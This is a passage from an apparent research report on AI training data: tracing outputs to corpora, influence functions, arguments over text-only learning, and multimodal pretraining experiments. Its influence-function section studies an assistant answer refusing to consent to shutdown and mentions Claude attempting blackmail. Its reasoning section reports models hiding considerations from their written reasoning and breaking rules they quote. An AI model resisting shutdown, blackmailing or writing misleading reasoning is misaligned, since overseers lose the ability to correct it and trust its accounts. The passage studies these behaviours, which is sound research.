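But the features change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. With two features and a rotation of 45 degrees, a concept that used to give $(1, 0)$ may now give $(0.71, -0.71)$. A probe that uses both numbers loses no information, but neither feature represents the concept by itself any more.

Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind, and other tests of the features gave mixed results. The team trained only one series of models for each condition. Developers usually mix synthetic text with human text and often get the synthetic text from other models, so the effect in practice could be much smaller. It is therefore worth testing what an autoencoder's features represent after each update to a model, as well as how well the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity. Text generated by a model can also pass on that model's preferences, as in the subliminal learning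 experiments.

### Finding exact matches in trillions of tokens

An open corpus lets researchers study the data of a much larger model without simplifying it. The Allen Institute for AI released *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, for research on pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that takes an answer from one of the institute's models and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

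The tool is fast because the researchers sort the corpus in advance. Take a corpus that consists only of "the cat sat on the mat". They list the text that starts at each word and sort the list alphabetically:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept". In the sorted list, this would go between entries 5 and 6. One of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with it, so the longest match is "the cat". The program finds the right place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

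The program repeats this search from every token in the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It then keeps those with the lowest value of

$$\prod_{i} p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is how common token $x_i$ is in the training data. This favours long passages with unusual words. For an average answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 passages. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation. In tests on 98 conversations, finding the passages and documents took about 4.5 seconds on average.

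In one example, the model solved a competition mathematics problem, and OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. The match proves that the developers trained the model on that step, which is useful for checking whether a test question leaked into the corpus, but the model might have solved the problem without that training. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true.

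A lack of exact matches in the training data doesn't prove that a model's answer is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but a competing method was much better at identifying the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks an exact match, leaving short fragments that appear in many documents. The same problem arises whenever a model restates something in its own words.

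### Influence functions

Influence functions are an older statistical method that addresses causes more directly. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose there are $N$ training examples and example $z$ gets an extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training would then give the parameters

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)\right]$$

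Let $f$ measure a behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $\nabla f$ shows how the behaviour depends on the parameters. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss on all the training data rises when the parameters change.

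In a model with one parameter, $\nabla f$ might be 3 and $\nabla L(z)$ might be −4. The influence is then $12/H$, which is 6 if $H$ is 2. If the rest of the data constrains the parameter much more tightly, so that $H$ is 20, the influence is 0.6.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to calculate or store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models of that size by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer's weight matrix separately and replaces its part of $H$ with a combination of two small matrices:

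$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

$A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million entries instead of 280 trillion. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the result.

The researchers applied this to an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage was about a man struggling to survive in the desert.

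This is a strong reason to doubt that a tiny model generalises from its data the way a large one does. It is also relevant to why Claude attempted blackmail. The passage about Hal fits Anthropic's suspicion that science fiction contributed, but the desert passage suggests that stories about people could have a similar effect. Neither passage is conclusive, because Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus and found that influence is usually spread over many passages.

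Their calculations also covered only pretrained models, although the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models that have been pretrained and then fine-tuned. In a case study on a fine-tuned open model, the researchers traced a stereotyped answer to pretraining passages.

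Estimating influence still takes a lot of computation, because each candidate passage needs its own gradient. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using a sample of 5 million documents, because using the full corpus was not feasible. The estimates can also be unstable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC performed poorly on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and that repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. Searching only 400 training examples may partly explain the poor performance.

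### Testing whether influential examples matter

An influence score predicts the effect of a tiny change in the weight given to a document in training, but a developer usually wants to know what will happen if they delete the document. Grosse and colleagues say that for neural networks, influence functions are a poor match for the results of real retraining. Influence functions describe what happens close to the trained parameters and would probably miss larger reorganisations during training.

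In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the predictions of influence scores by retraining four open-weight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, meaning declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used the scores to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted them or doubled their weight. If the scores were accurate, deleting the examples that supposedly weakened abstention should have strengthened it.

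Removing the chosen examples had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But rewriting the answers in those examples reliably raised or lowered abstention as intended, and worked much better than rewriting random ones. So the scores were useful for finding examples to rewrite, even though they didn't predict the effect of removing them.

This result comes from fine-tuning, and influence scores might work differently in pretraining. Still, if a developer traces a bad behaviour to certain documents, deleting them may not stop it. An open corpus lets anyone who can pay for the computing power retrain the model without those documents.

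### What outsiders can learn about closed corpora

Outsiders can't use any of these methods properly on most leading models, because the developers keep the training data private. Mahran and Simbeck say this has limited research on how biases in a model relate to its data. Liu and colleagues note that any company with access to its own full corpus could offer a tool like OLMoTrace, but such a tool might expose personal information and copyrighted text. Researchers can sometimes use a technique called membership inference to detect whether a particular document was in the training data from the traces it leaves in the model, but they need to have the document already.

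The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies name the main public datasets, describe licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most text.

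From such a summary, a researcher could learn that a company collected text from a certain website, but not which pages passed its filters or how often the model was trained on them. Only someone with the corpus can check whether a summary is complete, so compliance is also hard to judge from outside. The technical reports that companies publish with their models, such as those for gpt-oss and Beam, add little. A researcher who suspects that certain stories made one of these models misbehave cannot find out whether the stories were in its training data unless the company agrees to check.

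## Whether text alone is enough for general intelligence

Nearly all the models described so far learned only from text. Text is easier to search, filter and rewrite than other kinds of data, so a developer concerned about safety has a reason to use only text. But some researchers argue that no amount of text can produce general intelligence. If they are right, developers of general systems will have to add images, audio and video, with whatever risks those bring.

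This section asks whether a model trained only on text could reason about the world as well as people do, and so handle any problem described to it in words. A definition of general intelligence that included physical work, such as loading a dishwasher, would be less useful here, because any model without a body would fail to meet it.

### Words without things

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), gave the best-known argument that it could not. They separate the form of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of things speakers want to communicate, meaning is a relation

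$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that contains every pair $(e, i)$ in which someone can use the expression $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding $e$ means working out $i$. A corpus contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a model trained to predict text has nothing from which to learn $M$, however much text there is.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in her place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply with vague praise because similar messages received praise before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, since it has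 never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question in 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. The octopus could learn only from two people's messages, while a web corpus includes survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks.

Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would be enough. They answer that people keep saying new things about a changing world, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many responses. Their answer assumes that a system trained on form can only memorise. But the models that Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned on distances between cities inferred facts that the fine-tuning data never stated. Those models were still connecting words with other words, but they weren't repeating stored replies.

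Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program. They say it would fail because code doesn't include its own results. But they accept that published code contains unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output, and that a learner able to recognise these could learn some of what Java means.

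This is a large concession, because the web contains many such pairs, including worked examples and tutorials that print a program's output. In programming and mathematics, the thing an expression refers to can itself be written down, so text can contain both the expression and what it refers to. This isn't possible for a word like "coconut", which refers to a physical object, so text can only connect it to other words.

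The argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller say it doesn't apply to a model trained further on reading-comprehension questions, because those show how texts relate to each other. Post-training rewards a model for correct or helpful answers, so the strict argument doesn't apply to today's assistants, even if they have never processed an image.

Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. If interaction made the difference, adding recorded video to a corpus may not supply what text lacks.

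### The data that reaches a child

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, bases his argument on the amount of data. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, gives his figures for a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. That makes 2 megabytes a second for both eyes:

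$$2 \times 10^6 \ \tfrac{\text{bytes}}{\text{second}} \times 16{,}000 \ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600 \ \tfrac{\text{seconds}}{\text{hour}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \ \text{bytes}$$

LeCun's figure for the text is about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网's edited transcript of his September 2026 talk at a computer-vision conference. At three bytes per token, the total is $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. The transcript's figure of 60,000 waking hours for the child must be an error, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours.

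A small child has received about as much data through the eyes as a large language model receives from nearly all public text. Reading that text would take a person about 400,000 years. LeCun told Gamble, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

LeCun made similar arguments throughout 2026. In April he told an audience that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He also has a financial interest in the question, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build what he calls world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen after an action.

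The arithmetic is correct, but a byte is not a fixed amount of information. The information in a new piece of data $x$ depends on how predictable it was from what came before:

$$\text{information} = -\log_2 p(x \mid \text{everything before } x) \ \text{bits}$$

A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing after the first second. Text is also predictable, but probably less so. The vintage model talkie needed 1.14 bits to encode each 8-bit byte of descriptions of past events, so text of that kind can be compressed about sevenfold. If the visual signal could be compressed a hundredfold, a figure chosen only for illustration, the child would have received about a tenth as much information as the language model. The true factor is hard to know because the retina has already compressed the signal before it reaches the optic nerve. By LeCun's figures,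 that signal starts in 60 to 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye.

LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but he thinks it is dense with evidence of how the world works, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His reply is reasonable, because a child learns about gravity by seeing dropped objects fall in much the same way every time. Pure noise is the least predictable signal, yet nothing can be learned from it, so counting bits of information doesn't measure usefulness any better than counting raw bytes does.

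But the reply also weakens the original comparison. LeCun's proposed method, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), predicts only an abstract representation of a scene, which leaves out details such as where each drop of a spilled drink will land. So by his own account, a learner should discard much of the $10^{14}$ bytes.

LeCun's example of driving raises a similar difficulty. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of recordings from cars, along with what the drivers did, and still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. A billion hours is more than 60,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If that much visual data isn't enough, the bottleneck may be the way models learn rather than the kind of data they learn from. He draws this conclusion about current methods himself, but it makes the failures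 of language models weaker evidence against text.

People who are blind from birth also reach general intelligence, without any of the visual data in the calculation. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers that blind children get their data through touch. That may be right, but his figure comes from the optic nerves, so it can't show that touch provides a comparable amount. Blind people are good evidence that a learner doesn't need vision, but they don't show that text is enough, because they also hear, move around and handle things, and nobody has learned about the world from text alone.

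### What people write down and what they leave out

One argument for text is that it already contains the results of other people's observations. A four-year-old has seen thousands of objects fall but doesn't know that the same force holds the Moon in orbit. A physics textbook states this in a sentence. Text also covers things that a home camera wouldn't record, such as the structure of an atom or the causes of a war. Two datasets of the same size in bytes can therefore teach very different things.

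However, people rarely write down what everyone can see. Bender and Koller use the example of four-legged dogs. Hardly anyone says that a dog has four legs, so how often something is mentioned may not match how common it is. A model might have trouble with physical common sense because so little text spells it out.

*圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, recounts LeCun's example of a user who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many language models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there too. But written sources describe what happens at a car wash, so the information was probably available. The mistake looks more like a failure to use a fact than a lack of visual data.

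### The same structure in words and pictures

Researchers have also tested how much of the visual world's structure text models learn. Huh, Cheung and colleagues reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as vision models and language models grow larger, they become more alike in which things they treat as similar. They proposed that both kinds of model are converging on one statistical model of reality. On this view, pictures and text both reflect the same world, and a good enough learner could recover its structure from either.

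The usual test takes $N$ images with captions. For each image, the researcher finds the $k$ other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the $k$ other captions that a language model represents most similarly. Call these sets $A_i$ and $B_i$. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

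With 1,000 pairs and $k = 20$, two unrelated models would share about 2% of their neighbours by chance. If a language model and a vision model share 25%, the language model has learned a good deal about which scenes resemble each other, even if it has never processed an image.

A later paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), extends the finding to how representations affect a model's output. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a language model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the categories of an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately carried one model's directions onto the other's, and it also worked for words left out of the fitting. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions for two words and $R$ is the rotation, then

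$$(R u_1) \cdot (R u_2) = u_1 \cdot u_2$$

so a rotation leaves the relations between concepts unchanged. "Dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "spoon" in both models.

This partly answers Bender and Koller. They also imagined a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with no link between the two, and argued that it couldn't point to the dog in a picture. The rotation suggests that such a model could learn nearly everything about how dogs relate to other things. But the researchers needed some known matches to find the rotation. Text may therefore teach a model most of how things relate to each other, with a small amount of other data needed to connect that knowledge to the world.

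Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards and notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. It also points out that a representation depends on the data used in the comparison as well as on the model. This matters for tests with captions because a caption mentions what its writer found worth describing, so a high score gives little information about the parts of the picture the writer left out.

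Some of the vision models in these tests also learned from text. CLIP, which researchers often use, was trained on images paired with text, so we should expect it to resemble a language model somewhat.

### Visual ability learned from text

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied which kinds of text prepare a model for visual tasks. They trained language models on text alone, then connected each to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers. They then briefly trained the combined model to use the encoder's output. In the standard set-up, this training used a million captioned images, then about 2 million examples with images and 1.5 million with only text. Since every model got the same visual training, differences in the results came from the earlier text or from chance.

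In one experiment, researchers trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single type of source. The models that did best on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations had learned from code, mathematics and academic writing, or from text about art and food. The researchers then varied the proportions of different kinds of text. Raising the share of text that involves reasoning kept improving visual performance until such text made up about 75% of the data. A little text describing how things look was important, but adding more soon stopped helping.

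The best mix had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on 16 visual benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for the worst mix in the same search. The difference is small, and Han and colleagues used only one random seed. In a test with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a mix chosen for both language and vision scored 38.6%, against 37.3% for one chosen for language alone, which gives the result some support.

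Models trained on more reasoning text did better on visual reasoning with all three vision encoders tested. Perception, such as reading the labels on a chart, depended more on the encoder and the visual training. Among the text sources, ordinary web pages helped perception most, especially of smaller objects, perhaps because they mention such a wide range of things.

The experiment shows that text gives a model a head start on visual problems, but not that a model can do without images, because all the models received millions of them before the tests. Han and colleagues also didn't check which prejudices the models had learned from the text. A model that has learned from text to associate a job with men or women may apply that association when it interprets a photograph.

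### Teaching a multimodal model with text

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, tested nine models that could already process text, images, audio and video. They asked the models simple questions about videos and kept the questions that every model answered correctly. They then combined the facts from those questions into new questions that needed two or three steps. Accuracy fell to 64.1% for two steps and 62.3% for three. The models could identify each fact when asked about it separately, but they often failed to combine the facts.

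Cheng and colleagues therefore gave one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, additional reasoning training on text alone, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. They compared this with similar training on real audio and video. The scores are averages over nine reasoning measures and seven perception measures, and processor time is in hours on one graphics processor.

| Additional training | Reasoning | Perception | Processor hours |
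|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 77.4 | None |
| Audio and video | 47.4 | 79.1 | 655 |
| Text only | 49.4 | 76.4 | 284 |
| Text, then a little audio and video | 48.5 | 78.5 | 367 |

Training on text improved audio-visual reasoning more than training on audio and video did, at less than half the cost, but all seven perception scores fell slightly. A short final stage of training on real audio and video reversed that drop and kept most of the gain in reasoning.

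The kind of text made a large difference. The best results came from scripts that described a scene's images, speech and other sounds in order, paired with questions that required the model to follow people and events from one part to the next. When the researchers used general and mathematical questions for the reinforcement learning instead, the average was between 42.0 and 44.6. The scripts in the main experiment came from a dataset built around real videos, so they contained information that someone had first extracted from pictures and sound.

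In another test, Cheng and colleagues removed that connection by having a language model invent all the scripts, questions and explanations. The reasoning average still rose to 47.5. This is the study's best evidence that text can teach a model to reason about scenes. But Qwen2.5-Omni had learned to see and hear before the experiment, so the result concerns what to add to a multimodal model and can't show what a model trained only on text would be like.

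### Text-only models near the frontier

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which Cheng and colleagues describe as text-only, invented the scripts. It kept characters, objects and the order of events consistent across several segments of a fictional video, although people also reviewed its work. A model that handles only text can evidently describe a changing scene well enough for another model to learn from it.

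One of the closest comparisons of general ability is between two OpenAI models from 2025. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on text alone, while o4-mini also accepts images. Wallace and colleagues treated the two as about equally capable on general tests, so images are not necessary to reach that level on problems stated in words. But the models differ in other ways, both are well behind the leading systems of 2026, and such tests contain little that would reveal a poor grasp of the physical world.

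The leading commercial systems mostly learn from images as well as text, so their results don't test the claim about text. If one of them proves a new theorem, its developers can't conclude that text alone would have been enough, and LeCun can't attribute bad advice about a car wash to a lack of pictures. He also doesn't consider these systems a fair test of his own view, because they convert images into tokens and mix them with text, which he thinks loses most of what matters.

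A text-only corpus may still contain information from images, because some of the models that generate synthetic text can process images. Isolating the effect of images requires training otherwise matched models with and without them. The next section covers such comparisons.

### Reasoning that people can read

The safety argument for text is separate from the argument about ability. A model that works through a problem in ordinary language leaves a record that people can read and other programs can search. If an agent writes that it plans to delete a log to hide a mistake, its developers can stop it before it acts. LeCun's world models would plan by comparing predicted outcomes represented as abstract sets of numbers. People would need probes or similar tools to find out which outcomes such a system was comparing.

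LeCun considers chain of thought a very inefficient substitute for real reasoning. According to 鉅亨網, he also calls language models inherently unsafe, because they can't predict the consequences of their actions and because training only makes dangerous outputs less likely. In the system he proposes, a world model would simulate the results of each possible plan, and the system would reject any plan that broke a safety rule. He admits that the rules could be badly designed or the predictions wrong, but expects such faults to be easier to find and fix. This is a serious alternative, but it requires a world model accurate enough to foresee harm and a way to define harm in terms of the model's abstract representation.

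As of late 2026, researchers generally treat written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence of what a model is doing. It often reveals a bad plan, especially when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. But models can leave out considerations that affected their answers, and they can do some reasoning without writing anything, as the models trained on distances between cities did. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, a model sometimes quoted the rule it was supposed to follow and then broke it. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable could make the problem worse, since the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it does next.

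Longer explanations aren't necessarily better. When Han and colleagues raised the share of code reasoning in the training text from 0% to 100%, their models' explanations of visual problems became more than six times as long, but the share of explanations that another language model judged logically sound rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%. The models were small, but the result shows that a model can easily pick up the style of careful reasoning without much of the substance.

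Readable reasoning is a reason to prefer models that think in words, but those models need not be trained only on text. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained take in video and sound and can still write out their reasoning, though a reader can check less of it by reading alone. If a text-only model misreads a report, the reader can compare its reasoning with the report, but someone has to watch the video to discover that a multimodal model mistook a knife in a man's hand for a phone.

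## Adding images, video and actions to pretraining

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes late fusion as the dominant way to build multimodal models. Developers connect a finished language model to a separately trained vision encoder, then continue training on images with text. The language model has already learned a great deal from text by then, so it is hard to tell what the images added. Three experiments from 2026 avoided this problem by using native multimodal pretraining, which trains one network on text and images together from the start.

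### How a picture becomes tokens

Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, but images have none, so developers usually cut each image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that the model can process as it does a word. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels and cut it into patches of 14 × 14, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Their vectors came mostly from SigLIP 2, an existing vision encoder that they kept fixed. Wu and colleagues converted raw patches with a single layer learned during training instead of an encoder.

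Video is a series of images. Tong and colleagues took one frame per second, so an hour of video makes about 920,000 tokens. One training sequence of 4,096 tokens holds only about 15 frames. They wrote actions, such as a robot's turn to the left, as ordinary text containing numbers. Developers can also convert sound by cutting a recording into short stretches and turning each into a vector, but none of the three experiments trained on sound.

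The loss can treat images in two ways. Wu and colleagues calculated it only on text tokens, so their models read the images but never had to predict them. Rathi and Radford's loss masking did the same with medical words. The models that Tong and colleagues trained also learned to produce images, which ordinary next-token prediction can't do for vectors, because there is no list of candidates to choose from. They used a method called flow matching instead. It mixes the vectors of a clean image, $z_0$, with random noise $\epsilon$:

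$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0$$

Here $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The model learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the image, and the loss is its squared error:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t) - (z_0 - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the clean value is 2 and the noise is −1. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is −0.25, and the correct direction is 2 − (−1) = 3. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2, the clean value. The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and taking 25 such steps.

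Training then lowers a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{text}} L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{flow}} L_{\text{flow}}$$

Tong and colleagues gave text a weight of 1 and images a weight of 3. When they let these weights change during training, the generated images matched their prompts better, but perplexity on text rose from 15.06 to 15.36. So the developer has to choose the weights as well as the data.

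### Text with video, captions and actions

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. The models had 2.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion worked on any one token, because text and images had separate processing blocks in each layer. The researchers tried three multimodal mixes:

- video without any text;
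- web images with captions;
- video, captioned images and recordings of robots moving about, with the actions written out.

The model trained on text and video predicted held-out web text slightly better than the text-only model did. The model trained on captioned images did worst, and the one trained on the full mix did slightly worse than the text-only model. On a private collection of notes, which resembled the training text less, all the multimodal models did somewhat worse relative to the text-only model than they had on web text.

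Adding video did not harm language performance, as it should have if pictures themselves interfered with language. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused the harm, because they read so differently from web pages. They measured how much three sets of captions differed from the web text, and the sets that differed more did more damage to text prediction. Three sets is not many, but together with the video result this is fairly good evidence that the wording of the added text matters more than the presence of images.

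Tong and colleagues found, though, that captions were essential both for generating images and for answering questions about them, and that the full mix did best at the questions. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions alone.

The researchers also estimated how much data a developer should use as models grow. For a computing budget $C$, they fitted the best number of parameters $N$ and of training tokens $D$ as

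$$N \propto C^{a}, \qquad D \propto C^{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \propto N^{b/a}$$

For text, $a$ was 0.47 and $b$ was 0.53, while for images they were 0.37 and 0.63. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would therefore raise the ideal amount of visual data, relative to text, about 14-fold. The same calculation gives about a fivefold rise for a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer contains many small blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models that Tong and colleagues trained. If they are roughly right, developers of large native multimodal models will want enormous amounts of pictures and video, and someone will have to decide which of it to exclude.

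### Predicting what a robot will see

*Beyond Language Modeling* includes a test of whether a model can predict what the world will look like after an action. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's senior researchers, thinks language models lack this ability. In the test, the model gets four frames from a robot's camera and a movement, and it generates the next view.

A planner can use these predictions to steer. It draws 120 random two-second sequences of movements and has the model generate the frames for each. It then compares each final frame with a photograph of the goal and averages the movements of the five sequences that match best. The researchers measure how far the resulting path is from the one the robot really took.

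Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data plus 50 billion of general data worked better than training on 100 billion of navigation data alone. Of the general data, plain video helped most, but even text helped. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, performance stopped improving once navigation data made up about 1% of the mix. Most of the skill evidently came from general training, and a little navigation data was enough to teach the model the format.

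The model also responded to commands it had never been trained on, such as "get out of the shadow!", but the researchers show this only through examples and give no success rate. Two seconds of a small robot's movement is also a narrow sample of the physical world. The experiment supports LeCun's view that video teaches something useful about the physical world. It fits less well with his opinion that language models are a dead end, because the model's text-trained half did not hinder it.

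### Images added to a fixed amount of text

Wu and colleagues tested more directly how training on images affects a model's performance on text. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion parameters active per token. Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Some were also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and web documents that mix text and pictures.

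They tested the models on 16 text benchmarks. One of these, SpatialEval, includes questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words.

| Active parameters | Average of 16 tests, text only | Average of 16 tests, with 75 billion multimodal tokens | SpatialEval, text only | SpatialEval, with 75 billion multimodal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 128 million | 25.0 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
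| 340 million | 30.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| 590 million | 33.6 | 34.3 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| 874 million | 37.3 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 41.4 |

The averages hardly differ, so adding images did no obvious damage to language ability. On the spatial questions, the multimodal models did better at every size but the smallest. Their advantage varied irregularly with model size, although Wu and colleagues write that it grows. It was 9 points at 590 million parameters, less than half a point at 874 million, and 5.5 points at 3 billion. The test is also noisy. The largest text-only model scored 40.3 after 225 billion tokens but only 36.0 at the end of training, so a comparison made a little earlier would have had a different baseline.

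Adding images to pretraining takes some extra computation. Wu and colleagues estimate that a developer who adds 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token needs about 17% more computation to predict text as well as a text-only model. Simply adding those tokens to the original run would take 30% more, which is more than enough to match the text-only model. The estimate applies when the developer chooses the best model size for each amount of computation, so it doesn't show that a model of a fixed size would match the text-only model.

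In all these comparisons, the multimodal models were trained on more text than the others as well as on images, because captions and web documents contain text. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the images from that of the extra text. For example, a written description of a room might teach a model about left and right without any photograph.

### Pictures replaced with padding

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, with 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received the same meaningless padding vector in place of every image patch. Sequence lengths, settings and computation were also the same, so any difference between the two models must come from the images' content or from chance.

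The researchers measured the effect as the relative rise in loss when the pictures are missing:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{padding}} - L_{\text{images}}}{L_{\text{images}}}$$

For ordinary text, $\Delta$ stayed near zero, between −0.1% and +0.13%. For captions and other text that came with images, it was always positive and rose from about 3.4% to 8.1% as the computation spent on multimodal data grew 24-fold. Larger and longer-trained models therefore made more use of the images, but the images had almost no effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also close.

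Spatial reasoning was the exception. On 15 text-only benchmarks, the largest model scored 44.3% if it had trained on pictures and 39.9% if it had trained on padding. This is the cleanest evidence so far that a model can learn something from images and use it to answer questions that contain none. But the smallest models scored only about 15%, so most of the ability came from size and text. At 590 and 874 million parameters, the pictures added just over one percentage point, and at one of the six sizes they didn't help.

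The benefit varied with the task. Averaged over the training of the largest model, pictures added about 3 points in locating objects and in navigation, and 5 in planning. For spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was less than 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that the first three tasks require a model to keep track of an arrangement as it changes, whereas written rules and facts help a lot with the others.

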